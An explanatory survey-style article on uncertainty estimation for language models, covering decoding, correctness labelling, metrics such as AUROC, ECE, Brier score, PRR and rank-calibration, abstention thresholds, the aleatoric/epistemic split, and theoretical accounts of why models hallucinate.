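# Uncertainty estimation for language models: predicting whether an answer is correct

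## What does a language model produce, and how is a confidence score tested?

Uncertainty estimation for language models means giving each of a model's answers a number that predicts whether the answer is correct. A language model is a program that continues text, and chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large ones. They write wrong dates as fluently as right ones, so a score can help the reader judge an answer when its style gives little help. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest use, in which a system compares the score with a threshold and returns either the answer or "I do not know". If the score is low, the system can also ask the user what the question meant or use more computation to answer it.

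Any method that produces a confidence score is an estimator. Some estimators use the model's own probabilities, and some compare several answers to the same question. Others ask the model how sure it is. Still others are separate predictors trained on answers already marked correct or incorrect. Researchers can test any of these estimators by collecting many answers, marking each one, and checking whether correct answers tended to get higher scores than incorrect ones.

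### From prompt to answer

A language model produces an answer one token at a time. Tokens are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A separate rule, the decoding procedure, uses these probabilities to pick one token and appends it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. This loop stops when the chosen token is a special end marker or the text reaches a preset length.

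Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Strictly speaking, then, the model produces probabilities, and the text comes from the model and the decoding procedure together.

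Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which doesn't always produce the most probable answer. Suppose an answer can open with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (0.4), and that the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding opens with A and ends with an answer of probability 0.30, while the best answer opening with B has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by extending several partial answers at each step and keeping the most probable few. Keeping two partial answers would be enough to find the more probable answer here. On long texts, where there are far too many possible answers to check, beam search still isn't guaranteed to find the most probable one.

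Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature, $T_s$, reshapes the distribution before the draw:

$$p_{T_s}(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T_s}}{\sum_{w} p(w)^{1/T_s}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, so papers often call the greedy setting "temperature 0". Top-p sampling, often used with temperature, draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With any of these random methods, the same model can give different outputs for the same input, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*. Many uncertainty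 estimators depend on this variation.

### What counts as correct

Testing a confidence score requires marking each answer right or wrong. The label $z$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence score that an estimator gives the answer is $C(x, y)$. An uncertainty score $U(x, y)$ reverses the scale, so a high value means an error is likely.

The label $z$ is easy to assign for a multiple-choice question, because the chosen letter either matches the key or does not. Free text is harder to label. Exact match, which compares the answer with a reference string, fails on harmless variation, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10", an example from Liang and colleagues. Word-overlap measures such as ROUGE and BLEU, borrowed from the evaluation of summaries and translations, give partial credit for shared words, and the researcher picks a cut-off above which an answer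 counts as right. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) observe in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that the overlap stays high when an answer differs from the reference only by a "not", even though the meaning is reversed. Similarity measures that compare numerical representations of the two texts instead of their words also need a cut-off.

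The most common way to label answers as correct or incorrect is now to ask another language model. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) examined 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation that appeared between 2020 and March 2026. Of these, 26 used a judging model, 19 used word overlap, 14 used exact or near-exact match, 11 used semantic similarity and only 6 used human labels; some used more than one method. Only 14 of the 61 papers with automatic labels checked them against human judgement, even though a judge's errors can change which estimator appears to be best. Human labels are also imperfect, since two annotators who marked the same answers for the study sometimes disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones.

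Some tasks avoid most of this. A program can run against unit tests, and a symbolic check settles many mathematical problems. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, recommend such tasks because the check involves no cut-off and no judging prompt that a researcher could tune. (A program can still pass its tests and be wrong, if the tests are poor.)

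### A score for the question or for the answer

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times at temperature 1 and gives "Canberra" seven times and "Sydney" three times. One way to score this is to measure the spread of the answers, for instance by their entropy,

$$H(x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \ln p(y \mid x),$$

which comes to about 0.61 here and would be zero if all ten agreed. This number belongs to the question. It is the same whether the system ends up showing the user "Canberra" or "Sydney". Another way is to score each answer by the share of samples that agree with it, which gives 0.7 to "Canberra" and 0.3 to "Sydney". Xia and colleagues draw this line between the overall confidence for an input and the confidence that goes with each response.

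A score for the question can indicate that the model may be unreliable on the topic, but it can't distinguish a right answer to that question from a wrong one. Anyone choosing among several candidate answers therefore needs $C(x, y)$.

Experiments often mix decoding procedures. Ilia and Aziz marked greedy answers as right or wrong and tested seven scores on them. Some of these scores, including entropy, summarised ten further answers sampled at temperature 1. Xia and colleagues marked an answer generated at temperature 0.1 and drew 20 more at temperature 1. This is reasonable, but such a score measures the spread of answers from a different decoding procedure than the one that produced the tested answer.

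### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination and calibration are separate measures of how good a confidence score is. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Calibration is how closely its values match how often answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be right. A score is calibrated if $P(z = 1 \mid C = c) = c$ for every value $c$ that it takes.

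An example with five answers shows the difference. Their confidence scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the answers scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 are correct.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. About 60% of the papers that Ilia and Aziz examined report it. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold moves, but the area has a plainer meaning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $n_1$ right answers and $n_0$ wrong ones,

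$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0} \sum_{i:\, z_i = 1} \; \sum_{j:\, z_j = 0} \left[ \mathbf{1}(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(C_i = C_j) \right]$$

An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance level. The five answers form six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Five pairs are in the right order, and the exception is the pair with the right answer at 0.6 and the wrong one at 0.7. So AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) includes half-credit for ties, but the formula printed in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) does not. Taken literally, that formula would give 0 to an estimator that scored every answer the same, when the result should be 0.5.

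For calibration, the standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the score and the true frequency of right answers at that score. With finite data nobody can observe that frequency for each exact value, so researchers sort the $n$ answers into bins by score and compare averages:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n} \left| \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \right|$$

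where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ the fraction of them that are right and $\text{conf}(b)$ their mean score. Put the five answers in one bin and the mean confidence is 0.70 against an accuracy of 0.60, an error of 0.10. Give each answer its own bin and the error is 0.38. Nothing about the scores has changed, so an ECE means little without the binning that went into it, least of all on small samples.

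The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between score and label, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( C_i - z_i \right)^2$$

The Brier score for the five answers is $(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.25)/5 = 0.19$. The wrong answer with a confidence of 0.7 contributes just over half of the total. Poor ranking and poor calibration both raise the Brier score, so it is also a candidate for a training reward.

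Now halve every score. The order of the answers is the same, so AUROC is still 5/6. But the mean confidence drops to 0.35 while the accuracy is still 0.60, and the Brier score worsens to 0.2675. Giving all five answers a flat 0.60 has the opposite effect:

| Scores of the five answers | AUROC | Mean score | ECE, one bin | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
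| 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.2675 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 |

A good ranking can carry bad probabilities, and perfect calibration can come with no ranking at all.

Which failure matters more depends on how the scores are used. Someone who can check one answer in ten needs only the ranking, so the halved scores would work just as well. But if a person loses four times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, they should act only when the chance of being right exceeds 0.8. The halved scores never exceed 0.5, so a person relying on them would never act.

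Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor ranking. Many estimators produce numbers that are not probabilities. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, found values above 100 for semantic entropy, a measure of how far sampled answers differ in meaning. ECE is undefined for such scores until someone maps them onto the range from 0 to 1. Vashurin and colleagues do this by fitting a curve on a separate set of marked answers, constrained to preserve the order of the scores. Given enough marked answers that resemble the new ones, the curve can correct scores that have all been halved, but it cannot repair a bad ranking because it keeps the scores in the same order.

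### Rejecting the doubtful answers

A more practical test is to reject the most doubtful answers and see how much better the rest are. If the score is useful, the average correctness of the remaining answers rises as the fraction rejected increases. The area under this curve summarizes the result, but it can be high simply because the model is strong. In Xia and colleagues' comparison on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy was about 0.95 before any answers were rejected, and most methods had similar areas.

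The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) corrects for this by placing the area between two reference points, random rejection and an oracle that discards the wrong answers first:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 1 means the confidence score performs as well as the oracle, and a PRR of 0 means it performs the same as random rejection. A score that tends to reject correct answers first has a negative PRR. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) uses PRR as its main measure because it is robust to the balance of right and wrong answers in the data. PRR also works with graded quality, as *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) notes, so translations and summaries don't need a cut-off between right and wrong.

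With all five answers retained, accuracy is 0.60. As the lowest-scoring answers are rejected one at a time, the accuracy of the remaining answers is 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1. The oracle's accuracies are 0.60, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, while random rejection stays at 0.60 on average. The heights above the random line sum to 1.02 for the score and 1.35 for the oracle, so PRR is about 0.75.

Papers print the formula in two equivalent forms. Vashurin and colleagues explicitly subtract the random baseline. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), an earlier paper on the same software, prints a plain ratio of two areas, but it defines each area as lying between a curve and the random curve, so the baseline is already subtracted. Measuring the areas from zero instead would give 0.92 for the five answers and 0.69 for random rejection, which should score 0.

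Papers compute PRR over different ranges of rejection. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) integrates from no rejection to full rejection. *Efficient Hallucination Detection* stops at 50%, on the grounds that discarding more than half of the answers is rarely practical, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reports values for both 30% and 50%. If the sum for the five answers stops after two rejections, PRR falls from 0.75 to 0.39. Papers also define the curve differently. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025), random rejection gives a steadily falling line, as happens when one divides the remaining errors by the size of the whole test set instead of the number of answers retained. The five answers then get a PRR of 2/3. Comparing PRR values from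 different papers therefore requires checking both conventions first.

### Rank-calibration

AUROC, ECE and the Brier score in their usual forms all need a yes-or-no label, and with word-overlap measures the label depends on the cut-off. Huang and colleagues tested several uncertainty scores on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The negative log-probability of the answer had the lowest AUROC of these scores when the cut-off was below 0.2 and the highest when it was above 0.8. There seems to be no principled way to choose between those cut-offs.

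Their alternative, rank-calibration, requires only that higher uncertainty go with lower expected correctness. Let $A$ be the correctness of an answer, which may now be a graded quantity, and let $\text{reg}(u) = E[A \mid U = u]$ be the average correctness of answers with uncertainty $u$. A score is rank-calibrated if, for every $u$,

$$P(U \le u) = P(\text{reg}(U) \ge \text{reg}(u))$$

Answers at the cutoff for the least uncertain 10% should also be at the cutoff for the top 10% in average correctness. The rank-calibration error is the average gap between these two percentile ranks. To estimate it, Huang and colleagues sort answers by uncertainty into bins with equal numbers of answers, average the correctness in each bin, and compare each bin's rank by uncertainty with its rank by average correctness. On the TriviaQA answers, the error was 0.038 for negative log-probability and 0.151 for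 eccentricity, a measure of how widely sampled answers scatter.

Rank-calibration error depends only on ranks, so it isn't affected by halving every score or by a range that runs past 100. For yes-or-no labels, Huang and colleagues also prove that if an uncertainty score has zero rank-calibration error, some strictly decreasing function turns it into a calibrated confidence score. But for any two values above 0 and up to 1/2, there is a confidence score with the first as its rank-calibration error and the second as its ECE, so a small nonzero error on one measure doesn't imply a small error on the other.

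A perfectly rank-calibrated score can still be poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose a score has only two values, each given to half of the answers, and 62% of the more confident half are correct, compared with 58% of the less confident half. This score is perfectly rank-calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.52.

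## Why define uncertainty as the chance that the answer is wrong?

Checking scores against marked answers presupposes that a confidence score should predict correctness. Researchers also use "uncertainty" for other things, such as how much a model's answers vary or how little it has learned about a topic. Dhamani and Maher (2023), in *The Tyranny of Possibilities in the Design of Task-Oriented LLM Systems*, chose correctness. Their survey covers systems in which one or more language models work through a task, such as writing a program, and it describes uncertainty estimation as predicting how correct an output is for a given prompt and model. In terms of the label $z$, the target is

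$$P(z = 1 \mid x, y, \text{model})$$

and the uncertainty is one minus this. Any particular answer is simply right or wrong, so the probability reflects what an estimator can tell from the prompt, the answer and the model.

Dhamani and Maher wanted to estimate the chance that an answer is wrong because a system that can predict its failures can refuse the task, ask for help or change its approach. They sort the estimators into three families. Consistency-based estimators use the model's token probabilities or the agreement among several outputs. Learned estimators are separate predictors trained on the model's internal activations or output probabilities. Model-generated estimators have the model state how certain it is. The families can overlap, for instance when someone fine-tunes a model to state its own uncertainty.

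They also proposed giving every language model a "sister model" that predicts its uncertainty. An output depends on the training data, the prompt and the decoding procedure, and they set decoding aside because a system can standardize it. The other two are natural language, which language models handle well, so another language model might be good at judging them. They said it was unclear how to train the sister model or how it should report uncertainty, which leaves most of the design open. A builder would still have to decide who marks the training examples, whether the sister model sees any of the original training data, and what to do when the main model changes.

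### When to answer and when to abstain

The 0.8 threshold mentioned earlier follows from average payoffs. If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one costs 4 and "I don't know" scores 0, an answer with probability $q$ of being right earns $q - 4(1 - q) = 5q - 4$ points on average, which is positive only when $q$ exceeds 0.8. More generally, if a right answer gains $g$, a wrong one costs $c$ and abstaining is worth $a$, answering is better when

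$$gq - c(1 - q) > a, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \frac{a + c}{g + c}$$

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the case with $g = 1$ and $a = 0$, where the threshold is $c/(1 + c)$. If abstaining instead loses half a point because the question has to go to a person, the threshold in the example drops from 0.8 to 0.7.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) instead starts with a confidence threshold $t$ and sets the penalty to match. If a test deducts $t/(1 - t)$ points for a mistake, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above $t$. The paper recommends stating this rule in the test's instructions. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and 0.9 needs 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Ordinary right-or-wrong marking has no penalty for mistakes, so a guess with any chance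 of being right is better than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined are marked this way.

The rule compares $q$ with a threshold set by the payoffs, so it needs calibrated scores. If answers scored 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, a system with a threshold of 0.8 will give all of them and lose an average of half a point on each. Someone whose scores rank answers well but are poor probabilities could find a profitable threshold by trying several on marked answers. That amounts to calibrating the score at one point, and they would have to repeat it whenever the payoffs changed.

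If the probabilities are true, accuracy on the answered questions can't fall below the threshold, because each of those answers has a chance of being right that is higher than the threshold. He and colleagues describe this as idealized behavior. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to follow a target accuracy given in the prompt. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%. But at the 0.9 target, its accuracy on the questions it answered was only about 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks.

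### Uncertainty as the spread of outputs

The main rival definition is the spread of the model's output distribution, which entropy measures. Beigi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Uncertainty*, use "uncertainty" only for how much a model knows about an input, and "confidence" for the likelihood that a prediction is correct. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) defines uncertainty as the doubt a model shows about its output, but notes that researchers usually evaluate estimators by how well they predict correctness. So even people who define uncertainty as doubt tend to judge an estimator by how well it finds errors.

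Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability across answers, which is different from the chance that its answer is wrong. It depends only on the model's probabilities, so changing the answer key could flip every label without changing the entropy. If a user asks for a prime number below 20 and the model gives each of the eight equally often, its entropy is $\ln 8$, about 2.08, but it has no chance of error. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports the same effect in Google's Gemma-3-12b-Instruct, where correct outputs get higher uncertainty scores and become harder to tell from wrong ones when a question has several valid answers.

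Spread can still be evidence of error. *Semantic Energy* (2025) states that entropy would represent uncertainty accurately if the training data matched the real-world distribution of responses and the model had learned that distribution without bias. Real models are unlikely to meet both conditions exactly, so we need to measure how well spread predicts error.

### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

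An older approach splits uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and epistemic uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". A person may give each option a probability of one half in both cases. A dictionary settles the question about the word, but no such source exists for the coin. For language models, *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) applies "aleatoric" to ambiguous questions, such as "Who won the championship in 2024?", and "epistemic" to gaps in the model's knowledge. It objects that many estimators combine the two in one score.

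The source of uncertainty doesn't matter for a system that can only answer or abstain, with fixed payoffs. If the system needs a 0.8 probability of being correct to answer, it abstains at 0.5 whether the uncertainty comes from a coin flip or an unfamiliar word. The source matters once the system can reduce the uncertainty, for example by looking the word up in a dictionary. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make a similar distinction between an agent that must decide now and one that can delay or seek information.

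Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the split doesn't work well even in simple cases and breaks down in conversation. One common way to compute it treats the model's parameters $\theta$ as uncertain and divides the total entropy in two:

$$H[p(y \mid x)] = E_{\theta}\big[H[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big] + I(y; \theta \mid x)$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the candidate models, taken as the aleatoric part. The second measures how much the candidates disagree, taken as the epistemic part. Suppose a learner has ruled out all but two equally plausible candidates for a yes-or-no question, and one predicts "yes" with certainty and the other "no". Neither candidate has any entropy, so the epistemic part is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, its maximum. But other researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how many candidates remain plausible, which makes it close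 to zero here because only two are left. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of the two parts had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so the estimates carried nearly the same information.

Conversation also makes it hard to classify uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic. The question "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries. The user hasn't specified a country, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But a chatbot can ask which country the user means, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. If the user doesn't know or doesn't reply, it is irreducible again. The label therefore depends on what the system can and will do next. Kirchhof and colleagues still think the terms are useful during training, for example in choosing which data to collect, if researchers define them precisely.

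This is a good argument against fixed labels but a weaker one against tracking causes, because a chatbot still has to choose between asking the user and searching for a fact. The probability of correctness avoids the labelling problem, since the user's reply becomes part of $x$ and the probability changes with it. But that probability alone isn't enough to decide whether to ask or search.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also criticizes the split, and proposes to start from the decision someone has to make. Uncertainty is then the loss they should expect from their best action, given their beliefs. If the loss is squared error, this gives the variance. If they have to report a whole probability distribution and the loss is logarithmic, it gives the entropy. The same recipe works for a single answer that costs 1 if wrong and nothing if right. The best action is to give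 the most probable answer, and the expected loss is

$$1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)$$

which is the probability, according to those beliefs, that the answer is wrong. Entropy and the chance of error are therefore answers to different decision problems, and someone who has to use or discard a single answer faces the second one. The beliefs may be mistaken, however. The paper insists on checking them against an outside source, since a model's own uncertainty is not a reliable sign of whether to trust it.

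### Do the usual methods measure only consistency?

In their ICML machine-learning conference paper *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that most current methods fail this outside check by design. They call mainstream uncertainty estimation "just unsupervised clustering" because it sorts a model's outputs into groups without any information about which group is right. Their conference slides give the example of a model that answers "Sydney" three times when asked for the capital of Australia. The answers agree perfectly, so a consistency score would wrongly rate them as trustworthy.

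Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, fits this description. So do graph-based methods, which link answers by similarity and estimate how many separate meanings there are. Neither uses any information about whether the answers are true.

The case against P(True) is weaker. In this method, the model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true, and the score is the probability that it replies "True". Chen and colleagues call this clustering too, because the internal activations of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct form separate regions for high and low scores. But we should expect such regions for almost any score a model computes, including one that perfectly predicted whether answers were correct. P(True) can also give a low score to an answer that the model repeats every time. Like the other methods, though, it uses the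 same model to produce the answer and judge it.

Chen and colleagues don't classify three kinds of method as clustering: token-level entropy, ensembles of separately trained models, and predictors trained on correctness labels. Much of the same criticism still applies to token-level entropy, since it too is computed entirely from the model's own probabilities. In Dhamani and Maher's terms, the criticism applies most strongly to consistency-based methods, partly to model-generated ones, and not to learned ones.

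They add that the scores depend too much on settings. At a temperature near zero, all the samples agree, so a method based on differences between them does no better than chance. The methods also often rate different questions as most uncertain, so they can't all be measuring the same thing well. On QASC, a set of science questions, Chen and colleagues listed the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. The overlap between two lists, as a share of all questions on either list, was 0.08 for semantic entropy and P(True), 0.13 for semantic entropy and a graph method, and 0.22 for the graph method and P(True). Lists drawn at random would overlap by about 0.05.

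They overstate the "internal evaluation" trap when they write that current evaluation rewards self-consistency. Elsewhere they point out that researchers compute AUROC from correctness labels, so even unsupervised scores are tested against correctness, though the labels are sometimes poor.

Those tests often show a link between spread and error, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. The researchers drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the confidence. In base models, which have only been through next-token training, this share closely matched accuracy when the models answered directly. If a model's top answers were right only 60% of the time when they had a 70% share, it could lower its training loss by moving some probability away from them, so training should remove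 the mismatch. The explanation requires the model to be able to predict, before it writes anything, how its answers will be distributed.

So consistency can carry information about truth, and Chen and colleagues are wrong to call these methods "fundamentally blind to factual reality". But the link often failed after reinforcement learning or preference training, and when models reasoned step by step about mathematics. Many current chat systems are trained in these ways and also reason step by step. Their builders can fit a correction using answers marked right or wrong, but then the method is no longer fully unsupervised. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar approach, conformal prediction, which uses marked examples to turn scores into sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. If a score is often confident in errors, the sets will be large, so users can see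 that the score is weak.

Even perfect calibration leaves confident errors. If the top answer has a 95% share on each of 1,000 questions, it would be wrong on 50 of them, and those 50 have the same share as the other 950. Chen and colleagues want estimators to catch these errors, and propose measuring how many errors a score flags while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1% of right answers. A statistical link between spread and error can't separate right answers from wrong ones when the spread is the same. That takes other information, such as a search result or a program test.

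Someone deciding whether to act on a model's answer needs to know how often the model's confident beliefs are true. One could reply that an uncertainty score should match the model's belief, even when that belief is confident and false, because the fault is then in the model. That seems right for someone studying the model's internal state.

### When right or wrong is too simple

Many outputs have no single right answer. Two similar-looking questions from Beigi and colleagues differ in this respect. "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" will have a right answer, so a low probability expresses the doubt well. A probability of correctness means little for "What is consciousness and how does it work?" because there is no agreed answer to mark against.

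Ambiguous questions fall in between. If $m$ stands for what the user might mean, then

$$P(z = 1 \mid x, y) = \sum_m P(m \mid x)\, P(z = 1 \mid x, y, m)$$

Defining uncertainty as the chance that the answer is wrong can account for ambiguous questions, but only if the labels reflect what users meant. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the user means football. If a football answer is 96% likely to be right when the user means football and certain to be wrong otherwise, its probability of being correct is 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48.

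*From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 methods and the 22 benchmarks that at least two of those methods used. Only one benchmark included aleatoric uncertainty on purpose, and 17 tested question answering or commonsense reasoning. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, factual questions made up 6.3% of requests. An estimator that predicts correctness on trivia may not help much with the other requests.

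An answer can also be partly correct, such as a biography with nine true claims and one false one. Replacing the yes-or-no label with average quality helps, but an expected quality of 0.9 could mean one false claim in every biography, or nine perfect biographies for every worthless one. A reader who checks each claim might accept the first case but not the second. Chen and colleagues favor splitting a text into single claims and checking each against outside sources. Each claim then has its own label, but these labels don't show whether the biography left out something important.

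Users may also need to know why a model is uncertain. Kirchhof and colleagues want models to list the remaining possibilities, explain why they can't distinguish between them and identify what information would help. They accept that a number is better when another program has to determine whether to abstain. Calibrated numbers may not be enough for people. Devic and colleagues cite a study, on systems other than language models, in which participants did better with uncalibrated than with calibrated advice. Written reasons can also mislead, because a model can produce a plausible list of alternatives that has little to do with the answers it would have given.

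## How do the training data and the prompt affect whether an answer is right?

The training data limits what a model could have learned, and the prompt determines what it has to answer. An estimator with access to both might predict many errors, for instance by checking whether the training text ever mentions the person a question is about. Few people can run that check, because companies rarely release the training data of commercial models and public collections can run to trillions of tokens. The same fact can also be phrased in many ways in both the training data and the prompt, so a search for one string will miss some phrasings.

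### Errors from error-free data

False statements in the training data can cause wrong answers, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that a model can also learn to make errors from text that contains none. In one example, DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, an author of the paper. The prompt had asked for a date only if the model knew it.

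The argument compares writing answers with judging them. Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors, and the model has learned its own distribution $\hat{p}$. Its error rate, err, is the total probability that $\hat{p}$ gives to $E$. Now build a test in which half of the items come from $p$ and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model can act as a classifier on this test by accepting a text $x$ when $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|E|$ and rejecting it otherwise. If the classifier's error rate is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"), then

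$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the probabilities that $\hat{p}$ and $p$ give to the accepted texts as a group.

The proof covers the classifier's two kinds of mistake, accepting an error and rejecting a valid text. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes each accepted error with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice that share. For the second mistake, if $\delta$ is small, the model writes rejected texts about as often as they occur in the training distribution. Each rejected text has a probability of at most $1/|E|$ under the model, so the valid ones make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of what the model writes, and the other rejected texts it writes must be errors.

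The bound is nearly exact for a single unknown birthday, which has one valid date and 364 errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and is wrong on the valid half of the test. An error rate of 1/2 for the classifier and a $\delta$ of zero give a bound of $1 - 1/364$, or about 0.997. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 0.997.

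### Facts that appear only once

The next step is to estimate how often a model faces such questions. Suppose that every question has one right answer, picked at random and independently of the others, so that knowing one birthday doesn't help with the next. Let sr be the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

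$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The share of facts seen once matters because of an estimate by Alan Turing: the fraction of items that appear once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the model never saw, and a guess will almost always be wrong. So the errors in this bound come from unseen facts. The model could have memorized every fact that it saw once and the bound would still hold.

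The correction terms can be large. With 364 wrong dates and a share of 0.2, the bound is about 0.18 for a hundred million training examples and 0.08 for a million, before subtracting $\delta$. For ten thousand examples, the bound is negative, so it is useless.

The bound also depends on a small $\delta$. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large. Next-token training pushes $\delta$ toward zero, for much the same reason that it tends to calibrate base models, and later training can undo this. The result therefore applies to base models, and it doesn't make such errors inevitable in a finished chat system. (A small $\delta$ is also a much weaker property than calibration of a confidence score, because it compares two totals at a single threshold.)

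The theory also assumes that each fact has only one phrasing and that prompts in use resemble those in training. Relaxing these assumptions, or allowing false training text, would probably raise the error rate. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defined a fact as anything in the document distribution, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinated" whenever it wrote a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version removes this problem because $V$ can include true statements that never occur in training.

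Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether models make more false statements when more of their training facts appear only once. They controlled how often each fact appeared. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item in a list from the one before, on facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to 50%. They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies, and false statements again increased with the share of facts seen once.

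They also deliberately raised $\delta$ by repeating some training examples. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40%. But in two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%. A lower bound allows a poorly calibrated model to make fewer errors but doesn't guarantee it. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular error rate.

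### How often a fact appears and how well models recall it

Repetition in the training data doesn't always prevent errors. References to articles and books usually appear several times online, yet models have often invented them, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), the later version of the theory. They suggest this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

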